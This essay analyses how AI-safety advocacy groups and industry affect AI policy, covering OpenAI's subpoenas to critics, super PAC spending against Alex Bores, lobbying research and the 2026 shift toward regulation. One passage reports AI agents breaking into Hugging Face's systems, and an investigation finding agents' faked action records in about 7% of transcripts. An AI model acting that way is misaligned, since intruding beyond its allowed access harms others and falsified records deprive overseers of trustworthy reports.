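| OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another rival was behind its critics | Kwon and OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary | Musk was suing OpenAI and had tried to buy it, and most of the requests to Encode concerned him | Three requests went well beyond rivals, and the San Francisco Foundation had already told OpenAI that it had no ties to Musk |
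| OpenAI wanted to intimidate critics or bury them in paperwork | Calvin and Johnston | The breadth of the requests, and their timing during the SB 53 debate and the attorneys general's review | OpenAI apparently didn't pursue Encode after it refused |
| Aggressive lawyers went too far without much supervision | The journalist Timothy Lee, as a possibility | Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get | Kwon defended the requests afterwards |

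Kwon called the subpoenas routine. He said that Encode had joined a lawsuit on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that the deputy worked part-time as a process server and had phoned Calvin to arrange the visit.

Michael Page, a former litigator who used to work at OpenAI, disagreed that this was normal. He accepted that OpenAI could seek narrow, relevant evidence from outsiders, because it had accused Musk of harassment in the same case. But Encode's brief had disclosed how it was funded, and LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō hadn't filed one. Page argued that the common link between these groups was that they had all campaigned against the restructuring. He had helped with one of those campaigns, the "Not For Private Gain" letter, but anyone can check his points against the court record. James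 Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, also told Field that it was hard to see how funding from Musk would be relevant to the lawsuit.

Kwon suggested that The Midas Project had "suddenly" appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that his group was 19 months old, which would mean it started in about March 2024. Musk first sued at the end of February 2024, so the timing is closer than Johnston implied, but it is very weak evidence of a link to Musk. Johnston also said he had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and that his group had criticised xAI more harshly than OpenAI.

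O'Leary had a better reason for asking about money. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she wanted to know whether the groups' backers owned shares in competitors. Several large donors to AI safety have invested in Anthropic. But a list of donors would answer that question, so OpenAI didn't also need Encode's messages about SB 53.

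Kwon also said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only offered comments. One of those comments, in a letter to Newsom, was that California should treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the EU's code of practice. Kwon himself mentioned that OpenAI had signed the EU code, so the change would have excused it from much of the law, and his description is misleading at best.

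The documents show that OpenAI asked for much more than its explanation required, but not that anyone there set out to frighten critics. Even so, Lee's more innocent explanation would have been easier to believe if the company had apologised.

Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the subpoenas didn't seem great. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but argued that the company would lose public trust if it even seemed to target "the little guy". His view is evidence of how the subpoenas looked to a sympathetic insider, though he didn't claim to know why OpenAI had sent them.

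### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

Election spending puts pressure on the politicians who might act on a group's advice. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants a single, light set of federal AI rules, started in August 2025 and was modelled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake spent heavily against candidates who wanted stricter crypto rules and in support of friendly candidates in both parties.

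The network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. According to HR NEWS, the largest named donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who gave $25 million between them, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $12.5 million that year. One of the network's affiliates, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Meta set up separate committees for state races, two of which have a combined $65 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

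According to the same report, Leading the Future planned to advertise on subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. This makes sense for an industry that polls badly. Voters may not realise that such an advertisement has anything to do with AI, but the candidate it helps or hurts knows. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman, said the group supports policymakers who want "a smart national regulatory framework" that protects consumers and keeps America ahead of China.

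The network's first big target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former computer engineer who sponsored the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future pledged to spend millions to defeat him, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It spent about $8 million. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reported that groups linked to Anthropic responded to the attacks. Public First outspent Leading the Future, with estimates of its spending for Bores ranging from about $11 million in West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* to $15 million in NDTV Profit.

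Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores said in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example", according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

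It is hard to say what the $8 million achieved. The race was close enough that the advertisements could have decided it, but Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and most of the party establishment, so he might have won anyway. Bores lost despite Public First's larger sum, and some of Leading the Future's spending may have backfired by making him famous. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) rejected the idea that the money alone had decided the result, or that it would scare later candidates away from AI safety.

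The race was also unusual for its share of AI super PAC spending. Fortune (2026) cites a count by the newsletter Transformer that put the super PACs' total spending at more than $50 million by late June, with $22 million from groups like Leading the Future and nearly $28 million from groups wanting stricter rules. On those figures, this one Manhattan primary accounted for more than a third of each side's spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

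By November both networks had become more cautious. They had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS. Leading the Future made an exception for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. One committee in the network and another closely linked to it together spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, citing TechCrunch). In September, Brockman had backed out of giving the network another $25 million, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing the New York Times.

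Critics of AI companies spent money on elections too. A smaller fund, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and both lost. Public First also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill can therefore expect well-funded support as well as opposition, which probably weakens the threat Leading the Future was trying to make.

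Still, making an example of someone is meant to influence other people. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter rules on political money, told Scripps News that the spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). He may be right, but the best evidence would be bills that legislators decided not to write, which leave no public record.

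The allegation that anonymous accounts attacking the industry's critics online were tied to Leading the Future's network remains unproven. Supporting it would require payment records or testimony from someone who ran the accounts.

### Milder responses

Companies usually respond to criticism with something milder than a subpoena or an attack advertisement. When critics complained about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both companies insisted that they had complied, and OpenAI also promised clearer wording. OpenAI had made a larger concession in 2024, when it dropped the clause that stopped former employees from criticising it.

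Companies also consult their critics, though a group may not learn much from a meeting. Bell said that people from the San Francisco Foundation met OpenAI representatives months before the subpoena and asked about the restructuring but didn't get answers. OpenAI held listening sessions on the restructuring with other non-profits. Johnston complained that OpenAI sent his group legal demands about an open letter the group had organised with many of those non-profits.

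Nobody seems to have studied how companies choose between these responses. The known cases suggest that a company is more willing to give way when the change is easy to make, such as rewording a table in a safety framework, or when the critic can block something the company wants. Common Sense Media had a ballot measure that OpenAI would have had to spend heavily to defeat, and it got a negotiated deal. The known cases are few and mostly involve OpenAI, and there may be many private conversations that neither side has mentioned.

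The Midas Project provides the closest thing to a comparison, because it criticised OpenAI twice within a year. OpenAI responded with a subpoena in August 2025 and a public explanation in February 2026. The second accusation, that OpenAI had broken the law, was arguably more serious, so the seriousness of the charge doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI may have learned from the outcry over the subpoenas. It also had much more at stake in the first dispute, which concerned a restructuring its investors were waiting for.

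Another, simpler explanation is that a company can't subpoena a critic without a court case, and the deadline for gathering evidence in Musk's lawsuit had passed by February. The lawsuits that Florida and California have since brought could let OpenAI subpoena critics again. A group that has supplied evidence for either lawsuit should probably expect a subpoena, and some of OpenAI's requests may be reasonable.

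## How much do these groups change policy?

OpenAI's subpoenas and the millions that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores suggest that some people in the industry think their critics have influence, but they could be wrong. A group's influence is the difference between what a government did and what it would have done without the group, and nobody can observe the latter.

Groups make their influence harder to judge by choosing which bills to campaign on. Only about 12% of the AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025 became law, according to CCIA figures reported by Broadband Breakfast. A group that joined a campaign only once the governor backed the bill would have a far better record without changing anyone's vote. Groups also have reason to claim credit, because donors like to fund results. Other events could also have influenced policymakers. In 2026, groups were pressing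 for rules in the same weeks that AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, researchers resigned, companies asked for regulation and an election approached.

### Three ways to measure influence

The simplest method, which political scientists call preference attainment, is to list what a group asked for and check how much of it became policy. Anyone can repeat it, and it takes little enough work to cover hundreds of decisions. But it counts luck as influence and favours groups that ask for little. ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence and would score close to zero, even if its briefings had made milder rules easier to pass. A trade association that wants no policy change would score well in most years.

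Another method is to trace one decision through its drafts, letters, hearings and interviews to find when the text changed and who had asked for the change. California's SB 53 suits this method because the legislature publishes each version of a bill and an analysis of who supports it. The documents show that trade associations asked for certain cuts and got them, but not why Scott Wiener agreed. Some records deliberately omit who asked for a change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* received more than 60 responses to its March 2025 draft, at least a quarter of them from civil society. It explained what had changed but, as promised, attributed no comment to anyone. Tracing a decision can also take months, so researchers tend to pick bills that advanced and ignore those that failed with little notice.

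Researchers can also ask the people involved, who know about conversations that left no record. But participants misremember, exaggerate their own part and protect their allies. A legislator may credit a friendly group with a change she had already decided to make, or deny that a lobbyist persuaded her.

### Who wins in Washington?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the most thorough study of American lobbying, combined all three methods. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for up to four years from 1999. On about 60% of the issues, policy didn't change at all. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. The researchers explain that rich and poor organisations often end up on the same side, and that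 existing policy already reflects the advantages of the rich, so defending it is much easier than changing it.

The AI groups' record in Congress fits that finding well. In 2025 they helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which would have changed existing policy. They have so far failed to get a federal safety law, which would also change it. Congress's inertia could explain both results even if the groups had no influence.

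Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used preference attainment on a larger scale in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each policy within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income and high-income people and with the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and industries. The views of high-income people and the positions of organised groups each predicted the outcome, while the views of middle-income people had almost no separate effect. Business groups had nearly twice the effect of mass-membership groups.

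Critics replied that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same thing. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, used the same data and found that the two disagreed on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on only 53% of these. Omar Bashir pointed out that Gilens and Page's statistical model explained very little of why some policies passed and others failed. These are strong objections to the popular conclusion that ordinary Americans have no say. They are less damaging to the result about organised groups, though a group's support for a policy that passes doesn't show that the group caused it to pass.

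It isn't clear where AI safety groups would fit in such a study. Most have few members, so they aren't mass organisations like the unions. They aren't business groups either, though their money comes largely from rich donors.

### What studies of AI policy find

Researchers who study AI policy have mostly measured what groups say to governments. For example, in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources and checked a sample by hand. In comments of equal length, civil society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and more than three times as many research articles. Businesses relied mostly on websites.

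Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society groups act as "honest brokers" who widen the range of policies that officials consider. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't record what each comment argued for, and a group can cite 50 studies that all support the same policy. They also found that 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work, and that 13 of these were civil society organisations, more than any other type. Their findings count against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, but companies may have better ways to influence regulators, such as private meetings.

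The study can't show whether the comments had any effect, since many of the requests never led to a rule. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Tran and colleagues describe research in which agencies did respond to comments, particularly from businesses. But they also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love thinks agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule from legal challenge.

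Outside the United States, governments seem no more responsive. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared one AI consultation each in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses. Non-profits sent only 17 of the American responses, and civil society organisations sent three of the Colombian ones. The researchers found little sign that officials had used the feedback. They looked for published evidence that a government had done so, and would have missed cases where a comment changed an official's mind but the government published nothing about it.

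The consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan shows why a match between comments and policy doesn't prove influence. It drew 10,068 responses by March 2025, according to NITRD, the federal office that published them. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) analysed the submissions and found that companies disagreed on many points but broadly wanted light regulation, while civil society stressed risk and accountability. The administration also wanted light regulation, but it had already stated in its request for comments that the plan's purpose was to enhance American dominance and avoid burdensome rules.

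Interested parties also summarise consultations. In 2023 BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for companies, read a sample of comments to the US Commerce Department on AI accountability. In an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, it reported an "overwhelming consensus" that self-regulation was better than government standards. It didn't say how many comments it had read. It also mentioned civil society groups that wanted the government to license high-risk models, which is hard to reconcile with a consensus.

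Researchers have relied on interviews to study private influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues report on 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They asked how AI companies might achieve regulatory capture, in which industry influence produces rules that serve companies at the public's expense. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten. Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak rather than rules that shut out small competitors, and most didn't think companies had already captured American policy.

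Ten of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and none was with anyone then employed by a company developing general-purpose AI. The experts may well be right, but many of them compete with companies for policymakers' attention. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they probably wouldn't agree on which outcomes count as capture.

Research on the EU's AI Act has similar limits. Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith (2024) analysed responses to the Commission's consultations and found that all kinds of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses wanted looser rules than the others. They did not measure how far each group got what it wanted. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence more directly. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and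 searched for them in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, most often arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation".

But that argument is ordinary lobbying, and companies can make it and still lose, as they partly did when the Act passed. Birhane and colleagues also looked only for capture, in articles that journalists had chosen to write. Their count shows that companies used these tactics widely, but it is weak evidence of how often the tactics worked.

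Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, to email 7,355 American state legislators, randomly varying the message. They reported in 2023 that legislators were more likely to engage, for example by clicking on links, when the message contained a story about AI or expert information than when it was plain. Neither clearly worked better than the other. So a small non-profit can get a legislator's attention, and may not need evidence to do it, but clicking on a link takes far less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

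### Did the September letter work?

The coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 16 September is a convenient test of preference attainment because its 20 organisations made only three demands. The table compares those demands with two state laws, the voluntary White House accord, and the outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that Representative Lori Trahan published in November.

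| Demand | SB 53, September 2025 | Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 | FRONTIER Act outline, 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government sets binding safety standards | Partly met: binding, but companies write their own plans | Partly met, for the same reason | Not met | Partly met: companies write plans, but officials set minimum requirements |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | Not met | Partly met: auditors check only whether a company follows its plan | Partly met: an outside auditor, but voluntary | Met for large developers |
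| Federal minimum that leaves states free to go further | Not met: no state can decide this | Not met, for the same reason | Partly met: states stay free, but there is no federal minimum | Met |

The groups got five points out of 12, or 42%, if "met" is worth one point and "partly met" half a point. Judging state laws on a demand to Congress may be unfair, and leaving out those two cells raises the score to 50%. Giving the accord nothing, because the signatories had said that voluntary commitments weren't enough, lowers it to 33%. Counting only demands that a law now meets in full lowers it to zero, since both "met" scores are for an outline of a bill.

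Even an agreed score wouldn't show that the letter had achieved anything, because the groups were partly asking for things that legislators had already proposed. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 almost a year before the letter, and Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 ten weeks before it. Much of the FRONTIER Act also predates the letter. A June draft from the same legislators would have given licensed auditors full access to large developers' records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

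The letter came too late to have caused those provisions, but the groups could still have influenced them. Encode and the Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53 before they signed the letter. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also signed the letter, so those making demands and the lawmakers receiving them sometimes overlap.

Trahan's decision to let stronger state laws survive is the most plausible effect of the letter, because it came nine weeks later and reversed her earlier position. But union leaders and state lawmakers had asked for the same thing in June. Nearly half of the country's attorneys general did so on 24 September, according to Steele (2026), in *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*. Democrats then won the House, 16 days before Trahan published her outline. Showing that the letter mattered would require evidence such as an early draft, an email from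 Trahan's office or an aide's recollection that it had changed the argument, and none of these is public.

### Why did politicians turn towards regulation in 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face is the most obvious explanation. On 15 September, ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to urge House leaders to pass AI legislation, and gave the summer's incidents as their main reason. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that the members noted in their letter that OpenAI hadn't known for about a week that its agents had broken in.

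A non-profit's work reached these lawmakers, who cited the investigation by METR and Redwood Research as evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The investigators' findings included faked records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Lawmakers would have known about the attack anyway, because Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed it, but METR's work made it much harder to dismiss as a glitch. But the letter's signatories included Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had already written the FRONTIER Act, so the report more likely supported their existing position than led them to adopt it.

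The incidents can't explain how the turn began. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law five days before the attack started.

Employees' warnings came even later. Don Beyer, who led the House letter, mentioned "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" alongside the cyberattacks, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. The warnings brought in some lawmakers who rarely discuss AI, but most of what Congress asked for after Jacob Coxon's resignation was already on the agenda.

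Public opinion doesn't explain the timing well, because distrust of AI companies isn't new. Aaronson and Moreno describe a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, in which only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves. Public support also doesn't guarantee a law. In Gilens and Page's data, even policies that 80% of the public supported passed less than half the time. The election may have mattered more for which politicians it put in charge than for what it revealed about voters, who were angriest about data centres.

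The companies' requests are harder to set aside. Rebecca Kern of the news service The Capitol Forum said that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, so she expected less industry resistance to a federal bill modelled on them (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Industry consent also matters to some Republicans. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people building the technology, and that he wanted any regulation to be a partnership with them, Common Dreams reported.

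But the companies were slower than the groups to support legislation. OpenAI opposed both California bills before it supported Illinois's law. The groups probably contributed most in 2024 and 2025, when they helped write and pass a state law that other states, and then members of Congress, could copy. After the incidents, legislators who wanted to act quickly could work from existing texts. This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that September's letters and briefings persuaded Congress, though it is based on the order of events and the sponsors' public actions.

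### The failures

Studying only successes would make the groups look more powerful than they are. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same author and shared two of their three sponsors, and Newsom decided on them a year apart. The sponsors campaigned hard both times. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which set a standard of care, and signed SB 53, which let companies write their own plans, after his own experts had recommended transparency and Anthropic had backed the bill. These outcomes suggest that groups can win when they ask for something that a governor and at least one large company can accept. If so, SB 53 was not a victory over the industry. Two bills are too few, however, to separate the effect of the weaker text from that of the experts' report.

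Legislators also cut outside audits from both California's and New York's laws, and Colorado replaced its AI Act with one that EPIC considers weaker, Broadband Breakfast reported. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, when the incidents, the resignation and the companies' requests were all in the news. In the House, 11 bills from the Obernolte and Trahan package had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, Saxena reported. The federal turn towards regulation has so far consisted mostly of letters, drafts and a voluntary accord.

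Industry groups also fail to stop some bills. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Do the groups do harm?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used three survey experiments on the public to test the common charge that groups warning about extinction draw attention away from present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and unsafe chatbots. They showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 people in total. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the bigger concern.

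That is good evidence about voters, at least in the short term. It's weaker evidence about legislatures, because people can worry about two issues at once more easily than a committee can hold hearings on both. The coalition letter shows some crowding out. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories called whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots important, but left them out of the minimum they expected from Congress. Common Sense Media, which works mainly on children, signed anyway. However, California passed laws on both frontier models and children's chatbots within a year, so a legislature with enough time and willing members can do both.

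Groups can also spread weak claims. An organisation that mostly repeats executives' forecasts may make them sound like a consensus. Critics spread weak claims too. A legislator who relied on Sacha Haworth's summary of the June draft might have rejected it without knowing that it included compulsory audits.

The groups also risk helping companies get the kind of regulation they prefer. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The accord's outside auditors could have this effect if lawmakers felt reassured enough to delay binding rules. The groups' best defence is that they asked for mandatory audits two weeks before the accord, and that most of them have opposed voluntary schemes for years. State laws that leave companies to write their own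 plans are more awkward for the groups, because some of them sponsored one.

Nobody seems to have measured how often the groups' claims turn out to be wrong. The groups score companies' promises line by line, and someone could score the groups' own forecasts and descriptions of bills the same way. A legislator who takes briefings from several groups every month would probably find that record more useful than another estimate of the groups' influence.
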